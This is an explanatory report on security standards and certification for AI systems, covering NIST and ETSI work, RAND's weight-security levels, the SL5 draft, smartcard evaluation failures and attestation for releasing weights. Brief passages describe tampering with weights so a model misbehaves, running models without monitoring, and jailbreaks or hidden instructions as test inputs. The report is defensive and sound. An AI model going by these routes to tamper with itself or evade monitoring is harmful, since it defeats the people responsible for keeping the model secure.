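The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects and has renamed both. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) therefore became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). Earlier documents keep their old titles.

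SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for particular circumstances. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including language-model assistants, AI agents and the work of AI developers. It intended to release the first drafts by June 2026, but in October the project page still had only a concept paper and an annotated outline.

The outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, with factory maintenance and the screening of job applicants as examples. NIST starts from its list of known attacks on AI and finds controls that counter them. It also identifies which controls an organisation should already have, though these can still appear in the overlay with new advice, as the one on least privilege does. NIST tailors the selected controls to the use in question. It adds explanation to all 11 sample controls in the outline's table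 and sets a parameter for one, but does not change the wording of any. This fits the view in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) that AI systems will need largely the same controls as other software.

The other project, the Cyber AI Profile, is what NIST calls a "community profile", which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to the shared interests of a group of organisations. Despite its name, it is not a protection profile. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. One entry advises organisations to give AI systems unique and traceable identities.

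NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). The project page, now headed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". In April 2026 NIST was still considering whether to keep the draft's three priority levels, add a fourth, replace them or drop them. Priority levels help an organisation plan its work, but a laboratory cannot use them to decide whether a product passes.

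The ETSI standard and the overlay outline come closer to a protection profile:

| Part of a profile | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST's predictive AI overlay (outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Names some attacks, such as data poisoning, and tells each organisation to analyse its own threats | Links controls to attacks in NIST's list |
| Assumptions | No formal list | The organisation already has NIST's controls for moderate-impact systems |
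| Objectives | The 13 principles come closest | Protection against the listed attacks |
| Requirements | 72 provisions | Existing controls with advice specific to AI |
| Evaluation activities | Left to TS 104 216 | Existing assessment guidelines for SP 800-53 |
| Conformance rule | "Shall" provisions bind, depending on the organisation's role | The organisation adapts and applies controls as needed |

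Both documents have material for most of the parts, but neither defines a product. NIST also lets each organisation decide which controls it needs, which is nearly the opposite of exact conformance.

### Turning a provision into a requirement

One ETSI provision recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. A protection profile could make this a requirement using two components from the Common Criteria catalogue, both summarised in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Common Criteria Quick Reference Card* (2018). FAU_GEN.1 has blanks for the events to record and any extra information, and FAU_GEN.2 links events to users.

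| Part of a profile | Illustrative entry for the chat service |
|---|---|
| Threat | An administrator secretly changes the configuration so that the service gives answers it would otherwise block |
| Assumption | The host supplies the correct time |
| Objective | Administrators can trace every configuration change to an account |
| Requirement | The service shall record every attempt to change the system prompt, weights, classifier thresholds or enabled tools. Each record shall give the time, account, type of change, outcome, and old and new values (hashes for the weights) |
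| Evaluation activity | The evaluator makes one permitted and one forbidden attempt at each type of change, through every available route, and compares the records with a separate list. Any missing or incorrect record means failure |
| Conformance rule | Exact: the developer may not leave out any of the four types of change |

If administrators can make changes through a web console, a programming interface and a configuration file, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cases, few enough for a laboratory to test them all.

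The rewriting turns the provision from a recommendation into a mandatory requirement, moves the duty from the developer to the service, and substitutes a closed list for the vague phrase about configuration that affects how the system works. A product could meet the requirement without anyone reading the log. ETSI has a separate provision advising operators to analyse their logs, but no test of the product could show that they do. The profile would need another requirement to stop an administrator from deleting the records.

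Other provisions are much harder to convert. One requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but it specifies no attack potential or tolerable failure rate. A profile author would have to supply both, as in the draft requirement for a misuse classifier. Another provision requires "proportionate protections" for weights that could be confidential. Competent evaluators could easily disagree about what is proportionate. The draft SL5 standard is an attempt to be more specific.

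### Whether baselines will become profiles

ETSI's recent work gives some reason to think baselines will develop into protection profiles. The British-derived text went from a technical specification to a European standard in eight months, and a companion on conformity assessment is planned. ETSI (2026) has also announced a report that will apply the principles to generative AI and give more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

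In May 2026 ETSI also published requirements for one type of product, the platforms that train and run models in data centres or at the edge of a network. *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI, 2026) is for designers of these platforms and covers access control, the integrity of model data, audit, and isolation between users of AI accelerators (specialised chips). A binding annex maps the requirements to EN 304 223. The specification's aims include protecting models in storage, in transit and in use, so it is directly relevant to weight security.

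This specification would be a much better starting point for a profile than the general baseline, because a laboratory can define the boundary of a computing platform and test it. It still has no chapter or annex of evaluator tests, so a profile author would have to write them.

The argument against expecting baselines to mature is that they mostly describe what organisations do. None of ETSI's 72 provisions takes the form "the AI system shall". On a generous reading, about 15 describe something a laboratory could check by testing a running system. The rest include training staff for their roles, investigating suppliers and telling users about planned model updates. A company could do all of this well and still have a weak classifier. One provision requires developers to have tested their models as part of a security assessment, but does not require the models to do well.

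This argument is largely right about the baseline as a whole, but its distinction between products and practices is too sharp, because Common Criteria's assurance requirements already cover some of a developer's practices. For instance, the MindSpore evaluation included procedures for handling reported flaws, which overlap with ETSI's provision on a vulnerability disclosure policy. A profile author could therefore turn some provisions into functional requirements and others into assurance requirements, but staff training and supplier checks would mostly need an audit of the organisation.

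So a baseline is better seen as source material for a protection profile than as an early draft of one. TS 104 216 will help test this view. If assessors using it mainly inspect policies and records, conformity with EN 304 223 will give buyers little information about how well a product resists attack. Profile authors could reuse much of the work if assessors also have to attack the system under stated conditions.

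### Whether one profile can fit all AI

CLR Labs and ANSSI's working group both have reason to start with a general profile. Many AI systems have weights, training data, configuration settings and logs to protect, and writing a separate profile for every kind of product would take years. Late profiles have already delayed conventional products in Japan's scheme.

Existing profiles are much narrower, however. The Common Criteria Portal's *Protection Profiles* includes profiles for digital key applets, Korean single sign-on products and fake fingerprint detection. They also assume different attackers. The digital key profile requires AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis, while the single sign-on profile starts from EAL1, which includes only the lowest.

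A single AI profile would have to set one such level for both a photo app and a self-driving car. A low level would make the car's certificate of little use, and a high level would make evaluating the app far too expensive. Exact conformance would make the problem worse, since a requirement about refusing weapons questions makes no sense for a product that recognises groceries. Wording vague enough to suit every product could avoid this, but it would leave laboratories with nothing definite to test.

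A modular protection profile is the most plausible compromise, and the existing firewall and biometric modules show that the Common Criteria community can maintain one. The base profile could cover access to weights, configuration logs and the integrity of updates. Separate modules could cover misuse classifiers, image recognisers and agents that use tools, each with its own assumed attacker and tests.

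Profile writers could decide what belongs in the base by writing evaluation activities for three very different products, such as a chat service, an automated cashier and a coding agent. A requirement can go in the base if the same test works for all three with only the names changed. The configuration log would probably qualify, but resistance to adversarial inputs would not, because testers would need jailbreaks for the chat service, printed patches for the cashier and hidden instructions for the agent.

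## Security requirements for protecting model weights

The draft SL5 standard builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study in which RAND (2024) introduced the five security levels.

Weights need special protection because their owner cannot recall them once they are stolen. A company can change a leaked password, but a thief can copy the weights and run them on rented computers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that a thief could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words.

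A defender has to prevent tampering and unauthorised use as well as copying. An attacker might alter the weights so that the model misbehaves in certain situations, or an employee might run the model without its usual monitoring. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND consulted more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They include guessing passwords, exploiting outdated software, bribing staff, breaking in with weapons and finding a forgotten backup. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Fifteen of the 38 involve physical access, supply chains or human intelligence, and testing a server would reveal little about most of these.

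The experts scored each attack method from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for how feasible it was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Logged access, multifactor login |
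| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

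The SL3 requirement for interfaces that hinder copying is harder to meet than it sounds, because an engineer could copy the whole model by repeatedly running even a program that returns only one chosen weight. RAND suggests three solutions: a small set of functions that the security team has checked for such abuse, a strict limit on outgoing data, or an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave.

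A laboratory could not yet use these levels as pass/fail criteria. RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

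RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to research ideas, with 44 attack methods and a separate set of five levels. These ideas are harder to isolate than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

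The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its participants include data centre operators, chip providers and decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so.

Version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in ten families. The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so it reproduces NIST's controls, fills in some of their blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST tells organisations to use diverse technologies for whichever parts of their systems they choose, and the overlay specifies network encryptors from at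 least two suppliers. Filling in these blanks is similar to completing a component from the Common Criteria catalogue. However, the overlay has no evaluator tests with pass marks, and it leaves out many existing high-security controls that SL5 would also need. NIST plans to cover model weights in its own AI overlays.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

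**Weight enclaves.** The company keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Weight enclaves within this network contain the weights and the machines that need direct access to them to train, run or study the model. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, so engineers cannot write and execute code there interactively. AI models can still run research experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

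Each enclave must be in a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. The company has to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model at several distant sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

**Network encryptors.** Connections between facilities pass through two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to defeat the other. Both need validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of the secure area also need physical protection, such as hardened conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether these measures can secure a long-distance connection against a state.

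**Physical security.** The buildings meet parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that contain highly classified information. They have radio shielding, interlocking double doors and intrusion alarms, and allow no wireless devices. Racks that process the protected models need extra shielding that reduces electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Without it, an attacker might extract information from the equipment's emissions. The draft also requires security features in AI chips and extensive vetting of staff.

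A public chat service could not run on this network, because the standard allows no publicly accessible components. The main intended user is a company whose models are close to automating AI research and do their most valuable work internally.

### How long a model takes to leave

A limit on the rate of outgoing data can make stealing a large model very slow, even if every other defence fails. The time needed is the size of the weights divided by that limit.

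Suppose a model has two trillion weights. RAND advises assuming 4 bits per weight even if the developer stores them more precisely, since a thief could copy a less precise version that still works well. The size is then

2 × 10¹² × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB).

In one of RAND's examples, a server may send out 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. At that rate, the whole model would take

10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

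| Outgoing limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, a fast network link | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| 114 KB an hour | 1,000 years | 100 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need all the weights. Some models consist of many specialised parts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, or 100 gigabytes (GB) here. A limit of 400 KB an hour would let 3.5% of those 100 GB leave each year. To stay within 1% a year, another of RAND's examples, the company would need a limit of about 114 KB an hour.

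The limit must also apply to all users combined. RAND suggests that approved researchers could have perhaps 50 accounts, each with a monthly quota of 1 GB. An attacker who controlled every account could then remove 100 GB in two months, unless the enclave had a lower overall limit.

Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, but others thought they were ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use. The disagreement may partly depend on what the model is used for. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 400 KB an hour allows roughly 28 tokens a second, which could be enough for a small research team that needs only short results. A chat service sending 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 users would need 2 MB a second, enough to transfer 1 TB in less than six days.

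Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit on bandwidth but have not set a figure. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning text from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. It does not protect small secrets such as encryption keys, or stop someone from physically removing a drive.

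### A draft security target for a weight enclave

A short security target could cover an enclave's servers, server software and key store, and the device that controls its outgoing data. The assets are the weights, the keys that decrypt them and the ability to run the model. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Threat | Objective | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who controls a server sends out the weights | Make network theft too slow to be useful | No more than 100 KB shall leave in any 60-minute period, counting all connections together | With administrator rights on every server, the evaluator sends as much data as possible for a week, while restarting the control device and trying to change its clock. Exceeding the limit once means failure |
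| An employee copies the weights to a drive | Require two people for every copy | The enclave shall export weights only in encrypted form, after two authorised users approve that particular copy | The evaluator tries one approval, two approvals from the same user and an old approval, then inspects the drives. Any unapproved or unencrypted copy means failure |
| An attacker alters the weights | Detect changes before the model runs | The enclave shall refuse to load weights whose hash differs from the approved one | The evaluator changes single bits in 1,000 places, one at a time, and substitutes an older version. Loading any of these files means failure |
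| An employee runs the model without monitoring | Let only approved programs use the weights | The enclave shall run only programs signed with an approved key | The evaluator tries unsigned and altered programs, and programs signed with a cancelled key. Running any of them means failure |

The target would rest on these assumptions:

- Guards and locks keep unauthorised people away from the hardware.
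- The two people who approve a copy do not conspire.
- No cable or radio signal bypasses the device that limits outgoing data.
- The AI chips keep decrypted weights hidden from the rest of the server.
- The approved programs record every use of the model.
- Nobody had tampered with the weights before the company approved their hash.

A single violation is enough to show that a system fails one of these requirements, but a system that meets them all may still be open to clever attacks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could smuggle out data by combining several individually approved operations. The signature check would not prevent this, though the limit on outgoing data would restrict how much the attacker could take. The evaluator would have to look for such combinations during the vulnerability analysis, as well as running the scripted tests.

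Of the 43 controls in the SL5 standard, 21 cover physical protection, programme management, personnel, acquisition and supply chains, which a security target like this would mostly have to assume. The other 22 cover access, configuration, authentication, communications and system integrity, and many of these could become claims about a product.

The families are only a rough guide. The ban on cameras and microphones in secure rooms applies to the building, although it appears under communications. Tamper protection for chips appears under supply chains, but a laboratory could test it on the product. A laboratory can test only part of the rule that two people must approve sensitive actions, because it can check that the software requires two accounts but not that their owners are trustworthy.

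The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Security levels and attack potential

There is no official mapping between RAND's levels and the attack potential bands in Common Criteria, although SL1 to SL5 and AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 both have five steps. RAND's levels describe whole organisations and the attackers they face, whereas an attack potential score describes a single attack on a product. Scoring three hypothetical attacks with the general table shows how the scales differ.

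| Factor | Opportunist, as in SL2 | Engineer who works on the enclave, as in SL3 | Top state operation, as in SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Within a week: 1 | Within a week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
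| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of bespoke equipment: 9 |
| **Total** | **5, Basic** | **15, Moderate** | **57, Beyond High** |

The engineer's attack scores 15 partly because inside knowledge is hard for outsiders to get, but the engineer already has it. A product vulnerable to this attack could still pass at AVA_VAN.3, so the certificate would not show that the product meets the aim of SL3.

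The state operation gets the highest score possible for a feasible attack, so SL5's attacker is far stronger than the attackers that product evaluations usually assume. The score may overstate the resources a state needs for the attack. RAND points out that states develop reusable tools, so one more operation may take far fewer resources than building the capability from scratch.

AVA_VAN.5 could still be useful for individual parts of an enclave, such as the device that limits outgoing data, because a weak component might let an attacker avoid harder attacks. But strong components alone would not justify an SL5 claim for the whole organisation.

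### Where developers stand

Outsiders have little basis for judging which security levels the leading AI companies currently meet. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that the companies' levels were not publicly stated anywhere. Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would violate RAND's SL2 requirement to store them only on servers. RAND wrote in its follow-up study that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a much weaker claim than an audited finding.

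Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, but the draft states that the people named in its acknowledgments do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their participation also does not show that either company meets the standard.

### State laws on weight security

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

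The law does not specify a security level, a type of attacker to defend against or a test. A company could describe modest protections, follow them and comply with this part of the law. Weight theft counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a theft before anyone had misused the model might not have to report it under this law.

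Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. If it fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

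Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as using the same core template, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's independent audit in the other two. The Illinois auditor checks compliance and does not have to attack the system.

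A company could voluntarily make the Illinois audit more demanding by committing in its framework to have its weight enclave evaluated against a published security target. The law already requires the framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards. The commitment would give the auditor a specific promise to check, and the company could face a penalty for breaking it.

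## Smartcard certification as a precedent for hardware that protects weights

The draft security target for a weight enclave assumed that AI chips keep decrypted weights hidden from the rest of the server. Common Criteria laboratories have long tested a similar claim about smartcards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, whose chips hold secret keys. A thief can take a card home and attack it with laboratory equipment, so the chip has to protect its keys without guards or locked doors.

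*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,394 certified products up to November 2023. Smartcards made up 32% of all these products and 72% of the products with active certificates at EAL4 or above. According to conference slides by Slegers, smartcards account for 98% of all certificates issued since 1999 at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis. Almost all of the experience with testing against strong attackers therefore comes from smartcards.

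### A small target in hostile hands

Four chip makers, Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, wrote the current profile for smartcard chips, *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), numbered PP-0084. Its target of evaluation covers the chip's circuits and memories, any software the chip maker supplies, the configuration data and the guidance, but not the program that makes the chip a bank card or a passport. The profile requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential, and notes that typically nobody can control a chip's surroundings once it is in use.

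The profile lists seven threats. An attacker may:

- infer secrets from the chip's power use, timing or emissions
- probe the circuits directly
- cause errors with light or a sudden change in voltage
- alter the circuits or the stored data
- force the chip to leak information that it normally would not
- misuse functions intended for factory testing
- predict its random numbers.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified this version on 25 February 2026. According to BSI (2026), the main changes since 2014 are the move to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, a new optional package for controlling access to memory, and one cryptography package in place of three. The core threats seem to have changed little in 12 years, which is unlikely to be true of attacks on AI systems.

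The industry association Eurosmart has also announced a companion document, PP-0125. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) describes it as "multi-assurance", meaning evaluators can examine some parts of a chip more deeply than others. An AI accelerator would probably need the same kind of evaluation, because only some of its circuits handle keys.

### A shared attack list and scoring table

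Smartcard laboratories start each evaluation from a published guide to known attacks rather than an open search of the research literature. The guide, published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on evaluators' experience and on a working group of attack specialists. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (ENISA, 2025) describes nine groups of attacks, including fault injection, side-channel attacks (which use signals such as emissions) and attacks on random number generators. Version 2 has applied since December 2025 (ENISA, 2025).

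The guide also contains the smartcard evaluators' own scoring table, which adds separate points for working out an attack and for repeating it on another card. These are the points for time:

| Time needed | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |

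An attack gets more points for being slow to repeat than for being slow to discover, presumably because an attack that takes weeks per card cannot affect many cards. But if the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, the repeat phase gets no points.

This exception matters for AI because every server running a model has the same weights, so a thief who extracts them from one server doesn't need to attack another. ENISA also contrasts a card whose individual keys the operator can cancel within days with one that holds keys for a whole system. A week-long attack may be useless against the first card, but a year-long attack may still be worthwhile against the second, whose keys are comparable to model weights.

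ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. The developer may challenge the evaluators' score for an attack. If the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides the score.

### Reusing a chip's certificate

Composite evaluation lets a product reuse the certificate of a component it is built on. A laboratory first evaluates the chip, and a second evaluation then covers the software running on it. The second evaluation must also address the assumptions made in the first, for instance that the software handles secret data properly and does not undermine the chip's defences.

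Reusing a chip's test results for every card built on it saves a lot of work. ENISA puts the testing for a composite product at one to three person-months. If a new chip takes three person-months to test, and ten companies each build a card on it that takes two more, the total is 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 person-months. If a laboratory had to test the chip again for every card, the total would be 10 × (3 + 2) = 50.

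Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of smartcards reuse a certified component, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. These shares are approximate because they rely on a machine-learning classifier, with an expected accuracy above 90%, to sort the references between certificates. Because of reuse, a flaw in one chip can affect many certified products. To limit the risk from old results, the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain every 18 months.

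### ROCA

The best-known failure of this system is ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made it practical to calculate them from the public key.

Researchers at Masaryk University and two partner organisations found the flaw in January 2017 and announced it that October. According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, certified devices had contained it since at least 2012. It affected identity documents, login tokens and chips that check a computer's software at start-up. An attacker without physical access to the device could break a 1,024-bit key for $40 to $80 of computing time, and a 2,048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000.

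In Janovsky and colleagues' study, the chip that the most products depended on contained the vulnerable software. Seventy-seven other certified products relied on that chip directly or indirectly.

The researchers found ROCA by studying statistics from many keys, without taking apart the chip or its software. A laboratory could have tested the random number generator correctly and still missed the flaw, because it did not depend on a weak generator. ROCA suggests that laboratories skilled in physical attacks may overlook a mathematical weakness in a product's ordinary output. An evaluator of AI hardware could make a similar mistake by concentrating on the chip and neglecting the software that creates its keys.

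### EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK is more troubling because it is a side-channel attack, a type of attack that smartcard laboratories specialise in testing for. In a study by the French security company NinjaLab, Roche (2024) found the flaw in Infineon's software for ECDSA, another signature method. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

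For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number *k* that it must never reveal. If *d* is the private key, *h* a number computed from the message, and *N* a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *N*.

The time the chip took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied slightly with *k*, and its electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. Infineon had tried to hide *k* by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number. But there are only about 4.3 billion such numbers, so an attacker who recovers the product can try them all.

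The attacker has to open the device and record its emissions for a few minutes, then spend an hour to a day on calculations. The equipment costs €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Under ENISA's table, the attack would get 5 points for taking more than a month to develop and 3 for being repeatable within a day. Evaluators would then add points for the other factors.

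Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular login token. Every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 is vulnerable, and owners cannot update them. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a hardware security module that stores keys for servers. Roche suspects that the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that uses Infineon's cryptographic library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this but developed a patch. Germany's identity card is not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

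The figure of 80 evaluations probably overstates the laboratories' failure. Roche counts 77 certification reports on 19 chip models, and many of these reports are re-certifications of the same chip. Later evaluators may have relied on earlier work instead of searching independently for flaws. Researchers had also considered this way of computing *k*⁻¹ safe, because nobody had published a side-channel attack on it.

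Still, the evaluators had the source code, which Roche lacked. EUCLEAK therefore suggests that a shared attack list helps laboratories test known methods consistently but may also lead them all to overlook the same gap. A sensible rule for AI hardware would have a new laboratory repeat part of the vulnerability analysis at each re-certification.

These failures do not show that smartcard evaluation is useless. Laboratories do not publish the flaws they require developers to fix before certification, so outsiders see the failures more easily than the successes. Roche advises people to keep using affected tokens, because a remote attacker cannot use EUCLEAK and the tokens protect against fake login pages.

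Certification bodies responded to the attack. On 2 October 2024, a month after Roche published it, BSI (2024) certified a new version of an Infineon Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and helps a computer check its software at start-up. Slides by Roche (2025) list this version among those with new cryptographic software. They also list new software for all but the oldest of the four affected chip families.

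Servers can also contain certified TPMs, but such a certificate covers only the module. An October 2024 certificate, for example, covers an Infineon SLB9672 with specified firmware at AVA_VAN.4. It provides no assurance about the server's processor, memory or AI accelerators, which handle the decrypted weights.

### Releasing keys only to approved servers

Confidential computing is the closest equivalent of a smartcard for this larger hardware. A processor or accelerator runs a program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates the program from the machine's other software, including the operator's. Encryption already protects weights in storage and in transit, and the environment is meant to protect them while the model runs.

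The owner of the weights also needs to know what is running in the environment before handing over the decryption key. In remote attestation, the hardware provides signed evidence of this, including a measurement (a fingerprint of the software that the environment has loaded).

On 10 September 2026, Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that the confidential computing company OPAQUE had released a standard for using attestation to protect weights. The Weight Custody Manifest is for companies that let customers run a model on the customers' own infrastructure. A manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to use them. The key release works like this:

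1. The server asks a key broker, a service that guards the decryption key, for access.
2. The broker sends a challenge that is valid only once.
3. The server's processor, and its accelerator if the manifest requires it, sign evidence that includes the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the hardware's certificates, and whether the manifest allows the measurement.
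5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only the approved environment can read it.

The challenge prevents a server from reusing old evidence. The temporary key stops someone from passing on another server's evidence and receiving a readable key. The server must also renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop running the model and erase the key.

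OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the server as one ordinary Python program, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The demonstration is good evidence that the release rules work as written, but it does not test whether any chip keeps weights secret.

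OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges these limits in the Agentic AI Foundation's article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, describing the test run as a self-test and not an independent certification. The article also notes that an approved measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation will still confirm that the server is running the approved program. Someone still has to examine the program, which a Common Criteria laboratory could do.

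### Attackers who can open the server

The smartcard profile explicitly includes attackers who probe a chip or measure its emissions. Siddique defines a trusted execution environment as isolation from outside software, which is narrower protection. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and that OPAQUE refers to this research but does not claim to have solved the problem.

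A physical attack could defeat the key release while passing all its checks. A customer could extract the secret key that a genuine chip uses to sign its evidence, then sign a false statement that the approved software is running, add a temporary key of their own, and receive the key to the weights. The signature would be valid, so the broker could not tell that it came from a stolen key. Revocation would help only after someone discovered the theft.

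If the developer runs the data centre, a security target can reasonably assume guards and locks, as the draft for a weight enclave did. The assumption fails for the main purpose of the Weight Custody Manifest, which according to Siddique "protects the model from the customer", because the customer controls the building and employs the guards. A model developer in this position should check whether the chip maker's security claims cover an attacker who can open the server. If they do not, the developer is relying on the customer's honesty, as it would with an ordinary contract.

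### Short keys and enormous weights

A smartcard can keep its key inside one small chip and release only signatures. According to Roche, smartcard makers keep the hardware, software and communication simple so there is less to attack. They also accept technology that may look outdated, partly because certification takes so long. A company that sells AI accelerators competes on speed, so it could hardly do the same.

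The amounts of data also differ greatly. A typical ECDSA key is 32 bytes long, while the model with two trillion weights takes up 1 TB, about 31 billion times as much. If the model used all its weights for each token and produced 20 tokens a second, the accelerators would have to read 20 TB of weights a second in usable form. If each accelerator held 100 GB, at least ten would have to share the model, and the connections between them would need protection too.

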